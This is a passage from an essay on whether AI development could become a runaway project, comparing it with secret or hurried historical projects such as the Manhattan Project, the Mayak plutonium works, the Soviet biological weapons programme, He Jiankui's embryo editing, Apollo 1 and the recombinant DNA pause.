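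Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the loop keeps gaining strength, which is what people disagree about when they dispute whether r is above or below 1.

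In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model in METR's *Notes* that gave a later date, about 2032, for the automation of 99 per cent of AI research and development. He made this forecast before most of this year's evidence was available. Anthropic has data that could help narrow the range, including the analysis of bottlenecks that it removed from METR's assessment.

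## Was the Manhattan Project a runaway project?

AI that improves AI has almost no history to study, but the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, combined rivalry, secrecy and a small group of decision-makers. Some people now want to copy it for AI. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, so the project could have run away only in the social sense, in which people want to stop a project but can't.

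### A rival that had mostly given up

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939 he drafted a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), some of Einstein's letters mentioned Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist with close ties to his government who would know that such a weapon was possible. That was a reason to think Germany might try to build one, but not evidence of how far the Germans had got.

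Germany began research on a bomb. By 1942 it had mostly given up, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. That same year, the American effort began to turn from a research programme into an industry. The United States was racing a rival much further behind than it feared, as it later was during the missile gap.

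The mistake was reasonable at the time. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe for Germany's enemies, which puts enmity close to 1 in the race model. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) says that German work on the weapon was the main reason American scientists had pushed for such a large project, and that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe.

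### Half a million workers, and very few who knew

In late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper. By June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people, according to personnel records that the historian Alex Wellerstein examined. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, just under 1 per cent of the country's war spending. Most of the workers built or ran huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people.

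General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* that when he asked at his job interview what he would be doing, he was told, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!"

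The Manhattan Project kept its secret despite having half a million workers because very few of them knew there was anything to expose. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. Their recorded reasons for resigning were illness, a move, another job, poor conditions, the draft and wages, none of which concerned what the plant was for. A large staff restrains its leaders only if it understands what they are doing, so headcount can be a misleading measure of how many people would have to go along with a decision.

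Most politicians knew little about the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the construction at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb because they needed help getting the money approved without debate. The rest of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. Roosevelt had included his earlier vice president, Henry Wallace, in the small group that set atomic policy, but he did not include Truman, who succeeded Wallace in January 1945.

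Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April, from Stimson and Groves. Groves had written a 23-page report, and the meeting lasted 45 minutes at most. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much unfamiliar material in that time. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." By then Soviet spies at Los Alamos had been passing on details of the bomb for months, and the Soviet Union had learned more about it than Truman had as vice president.

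### When the German threat disappeared

An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos followed the armies across Europe to find out what German scientists had achieved. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it captured the papers of Weizsäcker, whose name had helped to raise the alarm about a German bomb in 1939. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon.

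The work went on. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, the project spent $69 million, more than in any other month that year.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day. Rotblat admits he doesn't remember the exact words. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

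Rotblat wondered why so few others left the project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. Colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these the scientists with a social conscience, and believed that most of their colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was writing some forty years later and relying on conversations, so his account is a witness's impression and can't establish how common each motive was.

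The money already spent mattered too. Stan Norris, a historian of the project, posted its monthly accounts in reply to Wellerstein's article. They show that by the end of 1944 it had spent $1.3 billion, about three-quarters of its total spending before Hiroshima. Anyone who wanted a bomb to use against Japan could now have one for the remaining quarter, so they could support continuing without committing the sunk cost fallacy. But some people evidently did argue that the spending had to be justified, because Franck and colleagues responded to the claim that Congress and the public would demand a return for their money. They replied that Americans already accepted large stocks of poison gas that nobody used.

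Secrecy made it harder for others to follow Rotblat. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented much of it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore never learned that somebody had acted on them. Some may not even have known that Germany was out of the race, since the Chicago scientists wrote that they had feared a German bomb until Germany surrendered.

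The project's leaders had less reason to stop than the scientists who had joined to deter Hitler, because the leaders had a wider purpose in mind and it had not disappeared. In the report he prepared for Truman, reproduced in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Groves wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." "Always" is too strong for a project that began out of fear of Germany, but the committee that supervised Groves had discussed the Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943.

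In the race model, a front-runner becomes more careful when it learns that its lead is large. The United States did not slow down when it learned that its lead over Germany was enormous. A developer that cites a rival to justify its haste might likewise find other reasons to hurry once the rival falls behind.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The project examined a worst-case accident. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and five others among them. Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

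Oppenheimer took the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, who was on holiday in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two concluded they needed more experiments to rule it out. Bethe, who would soon head the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability to be very low.

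Konopinski, Teller and a colleague named Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. It may not match the earlier reasoning in every detail. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it, so they calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain.

Any value above 1 means the fire goes out. To calculate the energy gain, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse nearly every time they collide hard enough, and that each fusion releases the maximum possible energy. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger. The main loss comes from electrons, which emit X-rays when very hot. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

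The energy loss was greater than the gain at every temperature. The margin was smallest when the air was at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the gain. A real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far larger. The three also calculated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to produce the dangerous temperature.

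Accounts differ on how sure physicists were before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. According to Inside Science, they already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it among his colleagues. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, writing that nobody could call ignition strictly impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". When James Conant, one of the project's scientific overseers, watched the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the flash lasted so long that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The often-quoted figure of three in a million for the risk the scientists accepted comes from an interview Compton gave in 1959, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

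Oak Ridge built an accelerator for these measurements and took them in the early 1950s. They showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they mattered, so the people best placed to notice an error in the safety argument did not know the argument existed.

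The physicists correctly concluded that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and their method was sound. They exaggerated each uncertain danger and still found a margin of safety. But they were checking a bomb that they were building themselves, and no known record shows that they raised the danger with Roosevelt or Truman. Hitler did hear of it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star.

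An AI developer would find it hard to follow this example. The Los Alamos theorists could put an upper limit on the danger because they understood how hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable equation for what a much more capable AI system would do.

### Two deaths after the war

Los Alamos was less careful with dangers that threatened only its own staff. Its scientists tested how close a piece of plutonium was to starting a chain reaction by surrounding it, by hand, with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core. The burst of radiation killed him 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two half-shells of beryllium apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then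 switched to running such experiments by remote control.

The rush to build the bomb seems to explain the accidents only in part. Daghlian's happened a week after Japan agreed to surrender, and Slotin's nine months after that, when no enemy was close to having a bomb. Habits formed in wartime may have outlasted the emergency. Slotin and his colleagues also knew how Daghlian had died and kept working by hand, which suggests that familiarity with the danger was as much to blame as haste.

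The dangers of both men's work were unusual for the project. Wellerstein notes that construction workers usually faced the greatest risks, from ordinary accidents such as being hit by a cement truck.

### Protest through the proper channels

By the spring of 1945 some scientists at the Chicago laboratory had turned from building the bomb to trying to prevent its use on a city. But on 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group that Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton brought this news to Chicago, and a group led by the physicist James Franck formed soon afterwards to study the question.

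The Franck Report, completed on 11 June 1945, argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because other countries already knew the basic science. It warned that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still did not surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of its allies and the public. If international control was hopeless, the report favored keeping the bomb hidden and lengthening the American lead.

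The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, though spying had helped it.

Compton had doubts about the report, but he passed it to Stimson's office and urged Stimson to study it. A panel of four scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) then considered the alternatives and wrote on 16 June, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) also recommended that the United States first tell Russia, France and China about its progress. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice. Six days later Ralph Bard of the Navy, an official with access to the secret, dissented in writing and asked for a warning to Japan.

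The people in charge heard the Franck Report's argument and rejected it. Military censors also tampered with the report. They inked out a full sentence in every copy and changed another, which had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", so that it referred only to considerations of military tactics. They also changed "million" to "thousand" in the report's claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

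Szilard, who had helped to write the report, tried to reach Truman directly. That spring, James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, refused to pass on a memorandum from him. In July Szilard circulated a petition. Early drafts opposed any use of the bomb, but in the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), Szilard and 69 others asked Truman not to use it unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. They also asked him to make the decision himself, in light of his moral responsibilities.

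According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that the petition go through the chain of command. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols gave it to Groves, who kept it until August. When it reached Stimson's office, an assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

Secrecy also limited how many people could sign the petition. At Oak Ridge, people signed it until the military stopped it from circulating, on the grounds that it revealed that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Most of the workforce couldn't have signed because they didn't know what they were making.

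Signing carried some risk. On 4 July, while Szilard was gathering support, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Two later lists in government files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that officials used them for retaliation. The lists don't prove that, but few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work.

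The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind. Stimson had already told him, in a memorandum of 25 April, that the American monopoly would not last and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation. Two of Stimson's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned of an arms race and proposed international inspection as early as September 1944. Warnings about the long-term danger could reach the country's leaders if they came from senior officials or advisers. Szilard's petition would have given Truman evidence that scientists on the project objected to the immediate plan, and Groves kept that evidence from him.

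### Who was in control?

Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. In Burr's summary of the debate, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice among several kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that he should use the bomb, and Robert S. Norris calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans". Groves said much the same in the 1960s, when he denied that there was a formal paper in which the president ordered the bombing of a particular place.

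Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood the plan. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. The military issued its bombing order the same day. The order listed Hiroshima among the targets and directed the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready, so the attacks would continue unless somebody stopped them. Wellerstein doubts that Truman knew a second bomb would follow within days. He acknowledges that his reading of the journal is a minority view. If he is right, Truman had the authority to stop the project but didn't know enough to use it.

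The best evidence that Truman could stop the project comes from the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready to use in about a week, sooner than planned. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing, because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Groves was still doing all he could to have the bomb ready, but Truman's order held.

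Stimson had also overruled Groves before the bombing by removing Kyoto from the target list. Groves still described this as interference nearly twenty years later.

The Manhattan Project was not a runaway project in the strict sense. No president or cabinet member tried to end it and failed, and when Truman gave an order to stop, the military obeyed. The scientists who objected had no power to stop it, but overruling its staff does not by itself make a project a runaway. The project also checked its gravest known risk before the test.

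The Manhattan Project showed that a project can escape correction by running away only a little. It started as a race against Germany, which soon dropped out, and it continued after its leaders learned this. A few officials decided how to use the bomb before most of the people with doubts knew there was a decision to make. Truman inherited a plan that would go ahead unless he objected, along with advisers who controlled what he knew about it. The same arrangement could have ended much worse with a less obedient military, or with a technology that could do irreversible damage before the first order to halt.

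Congress could debate the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima made it public. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, overseen by a joint committee of Congress. The law also made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, regardless of who produced it. The commission took over on 1 January 1947, almost seventeen months after the bombing.

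## What do other secret or hurried projects show?

The Manhattan Project had rivalry, secrecy and a small group of decision-makers, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to its troubles. Other projects had these causes in different combinations. They suggest that haste and secrecy do different kinds of damage, though the evidence is weaker than an experiment would give.

### Rivalry and secrecy at Mayak

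In 1946 the Soviet Union began building a plutonium works, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals. It was under intense pressure to catch up with the United States, which already had the bomb. Kosenko, a physician who treated people the plant had irradiated, writes in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010) that managers even shortened the time irradiated fuel had to cool before workers processed it.

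The plant was designed to release up to 10 curies of radioactive waste a day into the River Techa, but it released about 4,300 (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). Nobody knew this at the time because the discharge point had no instruments to measure flow or radioactivity. Officials attributed the lack of instruments to the secrecy of the work. Staff first took measurements in the river in July 1951, two and a half years after the dumping began. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, put the total release at more than 100 petabecquerels, or nearly three million curies, and date 98 per cent of it to the two years before December 1951. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, and many drank from it.

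The measurements shocked the specialists, and a committee had the plant send much of its waste to a small lake on the site instead. But the orders banning villagers from using the river were secret too. Officials told people the water carried brucellosis, an animal disease, and many kept using it. The state evacuated about 7,500 people between 1953 and 1961, after they had received most of their radiation dose. Kosenko later asked the plant's operators why they had not at least dug wells. They said they had hoped the river would dilute the waste until nobody noticed it.

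The most radioactive waste went into underground steel tanks, where several monitoring instruments had failed. On 29 September 1957 a technician saw yellow smoke coming from the tanks. A team went down, found the corridor extremely hot, turned on the ventilation and left without measuring the radiation. That afternoon one tank exploded, threw a 160-ton concrete lid into the air and released 20 million curies of radioactivity, about nine-tenths of which fell close to the plant.

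The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that Mayak had no plan for a nuclear emergency and that its leaders were eventually found at the Moscow circus. Soldiers told farmers to bury their harvest, and children did some of the work with their bare hands. Still, the authorities evacuated the three worst-affected villages within two weeks, far sooner than those on the Techa River. An explosion is harder to overlook than river contamination, which can stay invisible for years.

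About 3,000 of the plant's own staff quit in the months after the explosion. But managers kept contamination out of the closed city where employees lived, and life outside was so hard that people who had left asked to return.

*The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960, but that the American government withheld it to protect the image of its own nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford. The Soviet government kept the accident secret until 1989. Research on the victims still depends on politics. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes thirty years of joint American and Russian studies, which lost their American funding after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

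Soviet dictatorship explains only some of this. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and Americans living downwind did not learn of it until 1986.

### A weapons programme whose rival had quit

The rivalry behind the Soviet biological weapons programme was much weaker. In November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up such weapons, and soon destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them, in April 1972. A few months earlier its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Britain's draft of the treaty had included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both.

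Biopreparat, a new and supposedly civilian organisation, did much of the work. *Biological Weapons*, a guide by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the whole programme's peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000.

The Soviet programme was stagnating before this expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that in the late 1960s some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, probably revived it by arguing that the Americans would turn the new science of genetic engineering into weapons. Soviet biology was far behind, and he wanted money to catch up. In a story that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov says the party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

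Secrecy kept his argument from being corrected. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, and few officials had other information to dispute it with. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still doing the same work in secret. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme until mid-1971. Leitenberg calls the deception incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision.

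Much about the decision remains uncertain because its records are still classified and the scientists who have talked weren't cleared to know how their leaders reached it. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even the 900-page standard history doesn't settle why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to attack.

Biopreparat told outsiders that its work was civilian, and told employees with some clearance that it was defensive. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that they were developing weapons. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had this clearance, according to Leitenberg's lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The slides also quote the Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij, who thought that any adult would have guessed the real purpose.

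With the 1 per cent chance of exposure per person assumed earlier, somebody would almost certainly have exposed a programme of this size within a year. But its first major defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain only in October 1989. Every institute had two KGB departments, and leaving the country was difficult, so the chance per person was probably far below 1 per cent.

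### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The secret had nearly come out ten years before, in the spring of 1979, when workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not identify the disease even to the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what it was.

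Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the death toll at 68 or more. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the official figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths, and cites witnesses who reported about 105 deaths. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so nobody can be sure of the true number.

The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and its story convinced at least one very capable outsider, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The CIA had asked him to examine its evidence, and he doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible". He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The team saw autopsy slides showing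 that the victims had inhaled the spores, and it worked out where they had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most of them lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. Before those visits, Meselson had depended heavily on evidence that Soviet officials allowed out.

American intelligence analysts had reached the right conclusion years earlier, partly from satellite pictures of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, but they could not prove it to sceptics. The accident did not end the programme. Boris Yeltsin, then the local party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped and that the laboratories had moved elsewhere. A new plant in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

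### Leaders who could not, or did not, stop it

By November 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was discussing how to destroy the weapons before any foreign inspectors arrived. It set an 18-month timetable, but the defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, while advanced research continued.

In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling Western governments that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry withdrew the wording within a week, according to documents in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). In May, after British and American protests, the official who oversaw military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a summary of the biological weapons programme. Hoffman thinks the summary was so selective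 that it shows officials were lying to their own president. Yet the University of Maryland slides list Gorbachev as one of only four people who "know everything".

The Soviet programme came closer than the Manhattan Project to being a social runaway. Russian president Boris Yeltsin decreed its end in April 1992. He had promised to dismiss the officials who ran it, but he kept them. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to inspection, then dragged out the negotiations until they collapsed in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to inspection when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

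Gorbachev and Yeltsin may not have tried very hard. American and British officials raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg describes Yeltsin as unconcerned. Both men were weak at the time and had more urgent problems. The officials who ran the programme may have needed only to delay until their leaders lost interest.

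### One scientist and the people he told

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, did not need a large organisation to edit the genes of human embryos. In November 2018 a journalist discovered his trial, and He then announced the birth of twin girls from the edited embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safe ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child, so the girls bore an unknown risk for little medical benefit.

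He Jiankui wanted to be first, although there was no arms race and no known rival close behind him. His project was secret from the public and the authorities, but several scientists abroad had heard about it, and none of them raised a public alarm. Matthew Porteus, a researcher at Stanford University, said he had spent more than half an hour telling He why the plan was wrong. The American Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected in his reply and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to He's company for months.

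These scientists had little to gain from He's project, and some plainly disapproved, yet they treated it as a colleague's confidential business. It was also unclear whom they should have told. Outsiders' knowledge of a project is therefore a weak check unless somebody has a duty to act on it. Formal ethics review also failed, because He's team had forged its approval. Chinese authorities suspended the work within days of the announcement, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third gene-edited child had been born, and nobody could undo the edits.

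### A race in public view

The Apollo programme, the American effort to land people on the Moon, faced as much rivalry as Mayak but was far less secret. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, and President Kennedy had publicly promised a landing by the end of the 1960s.

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a launch on the ground in the spacecraft later named Apollo 1. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and the crew's last transmission ended about 17 seconds after they first reported it. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA, the American space agency, had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel.

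Openness helped make the response to the fire quick and thorough, though it did not prevent the fire. NASA's review board published its findings in April, and committees of Congress questioned the agency's leaders in public. The committees learned that a senior NASA official had sharply criticised the main contractor's work in late 1965 and that NASA had not shown Congress his criticism. The agency flew no astronauts for more than twenty months while engineers replaced the hatch, removed flammable material and changed the air used on the launch pad, but it still landed a crew on the Moon in July 1969.

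The Soviet trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961, and the Soviet space programme hid his death until 1986. Some writers have suggested that publicity could have saved the Apollo 1 crew. That is possible but doubtful, because NASA had not learned enough from earlier American fires in oxygen-filled chambers.

### A field that paused

Molecular biologists paused some of their research without waiting for an accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

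As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, officials and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the main American funder of medical research turned the agreement into rules for its grant-holders.

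Conditions were unusually favourable for the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, no company yet had a product to sell, and a delay of several months did little harm. The scientists could also see what their competitors published. Critics objected that researchers had set their own terms, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded a say over work at Harvard. The feared accidents did not happen, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, later considered the pause an overreaction.

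The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme around the same techniques. The pause on experiments worked among researchers who could observe one another, but it did nothing to restrain Biopreparat, the agency that ran the Soviet programme.

### The cases side by side

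| Project | Rivalry | Secrecy | Who decided | Outside check | What went wrong | What stopped or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Strong, though Germany was far behind | Very high | The president and a few officials | Almost none before August 1945 | Work outlasted its first purpose, and Truman knew too little | Truman's order to halt the bombing, then civilian control |
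| Mayak | Strong | Very high | Officials and plant managers | None | Poisoned river, exploding tank | Late measurements reduced the dumping |
| Soviet biological weapons | Weak after 1969, but officials claimed otherwise | Very high, even within government | A few generals, officials and scientists | A treaty without inspections | Anthrax leak, and orders to stop that had little effect | Defectors, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse, perhaps only in part |
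| He Jiankui | No known close rival | High, but some outsiders knew | One scientist with a small team | Ethics review, which his team forged | Irreversible edits to three children | Press exposure, then prosecution |
| Apollo 1 | Strong | Low | NASA's leaders and the contractor | Congress and the press | Three deaths | A halt of twenty months and a redesign |
| Recombinant DNA | Moderate, between laboratories | Low | Eleven signatories, then about 150 people | Funders, the press and local government | No known accident, but weapons left out | The scientists' own pause, then rules |

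Mayak and Apollo make the most useful comparison because both projects were racing the same kind of rival. Each took risks that a slower project might have avoided. NASA published the causes of the Apollo accident within three months, while the public waited about fifteen years for a convincing account of Sverdlovsk and more than thirty for the Soviet government to admit the explosion at Mayak. This fits the idea that rivalry makes mistakes more likely and that they last longer when a project is secret. But the deaths of three famous astronauts were much harder to hide than an illness in remote villages, and the American and Soviet governments differed in far more than their openness.

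The table provides less evidence about the effect of the number of decision-makers. Every secret project in it also had few decision-makers, so that effect is hard to separate from the effect of secrecy.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

These six cases can disprove sweeping claims about secret or hurried projects. The Soviet programme shows that a project can stay secret and continue despite a large staff and a treaty, and Apollo shows that a fatal shortcut can happen under public scrutiny. The cases can't show how often such things happen, because they were chosen for being famous.

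Secret projects that end without disaster leave little trace, and this could make secrecy look more dangerous than it is. Suppose there were 100 secret projects and 100 open ones, and ten of each ended in disaster. Historians learn of 90 per cent of all the disasters and 90 per cent of the open projects that went well, but only 10 per cent of the secret projects that went well. They would then know of nine disasters and nine successes among the secret projects, and nine disasters and 81 successes among the open ones. Secret projects would seem to end in disaster 50 per cent of the time and open ones 10 per cent, although the true rate was 10 per cent for both.

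Some secret projects went well. The American spy satellites that helped end the missile gap came from a secret and very hurried programme, which failed about a dozen times before it succeeded but is not known to have harmed the public. South Africa dismantled its secret nuclear weapons and then told the world. Secrecy can hide successes, but it can also hide disasters, as it did at Mayak, so the known cases could be biased in either direction.

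Martin and Halina raise a different objection in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argue that people who compare AI to the Manhattan Project or Apollo rely on the prestige of a success without showing that AI resembles it. The bomb's builders already understood the basic physics, had a clearly defined problem, and knew at once when they had solved it. They also had an unusual concentration of experts, enormous funding (about $30 billion in today's money) and a terrifying enemy. By contrast, there is no agreement on what would count as general intelligence in a machine, and the world's AI experts work for competing companies. Martin and Halina think a better comparison is the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal in private hands before regulators caught up.

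Martin and Halina wrote in 2019, and their point about money no longer holds, since data centres for AI could cost several times as much as the Manhattan Project. Their other points remain good reasons to doubt that a government could produce advanced AI on schedule by copying Los Alamos. They do accept one similarity: like the scientists who built the bomb, the people who build AI may have little control over how it is used.

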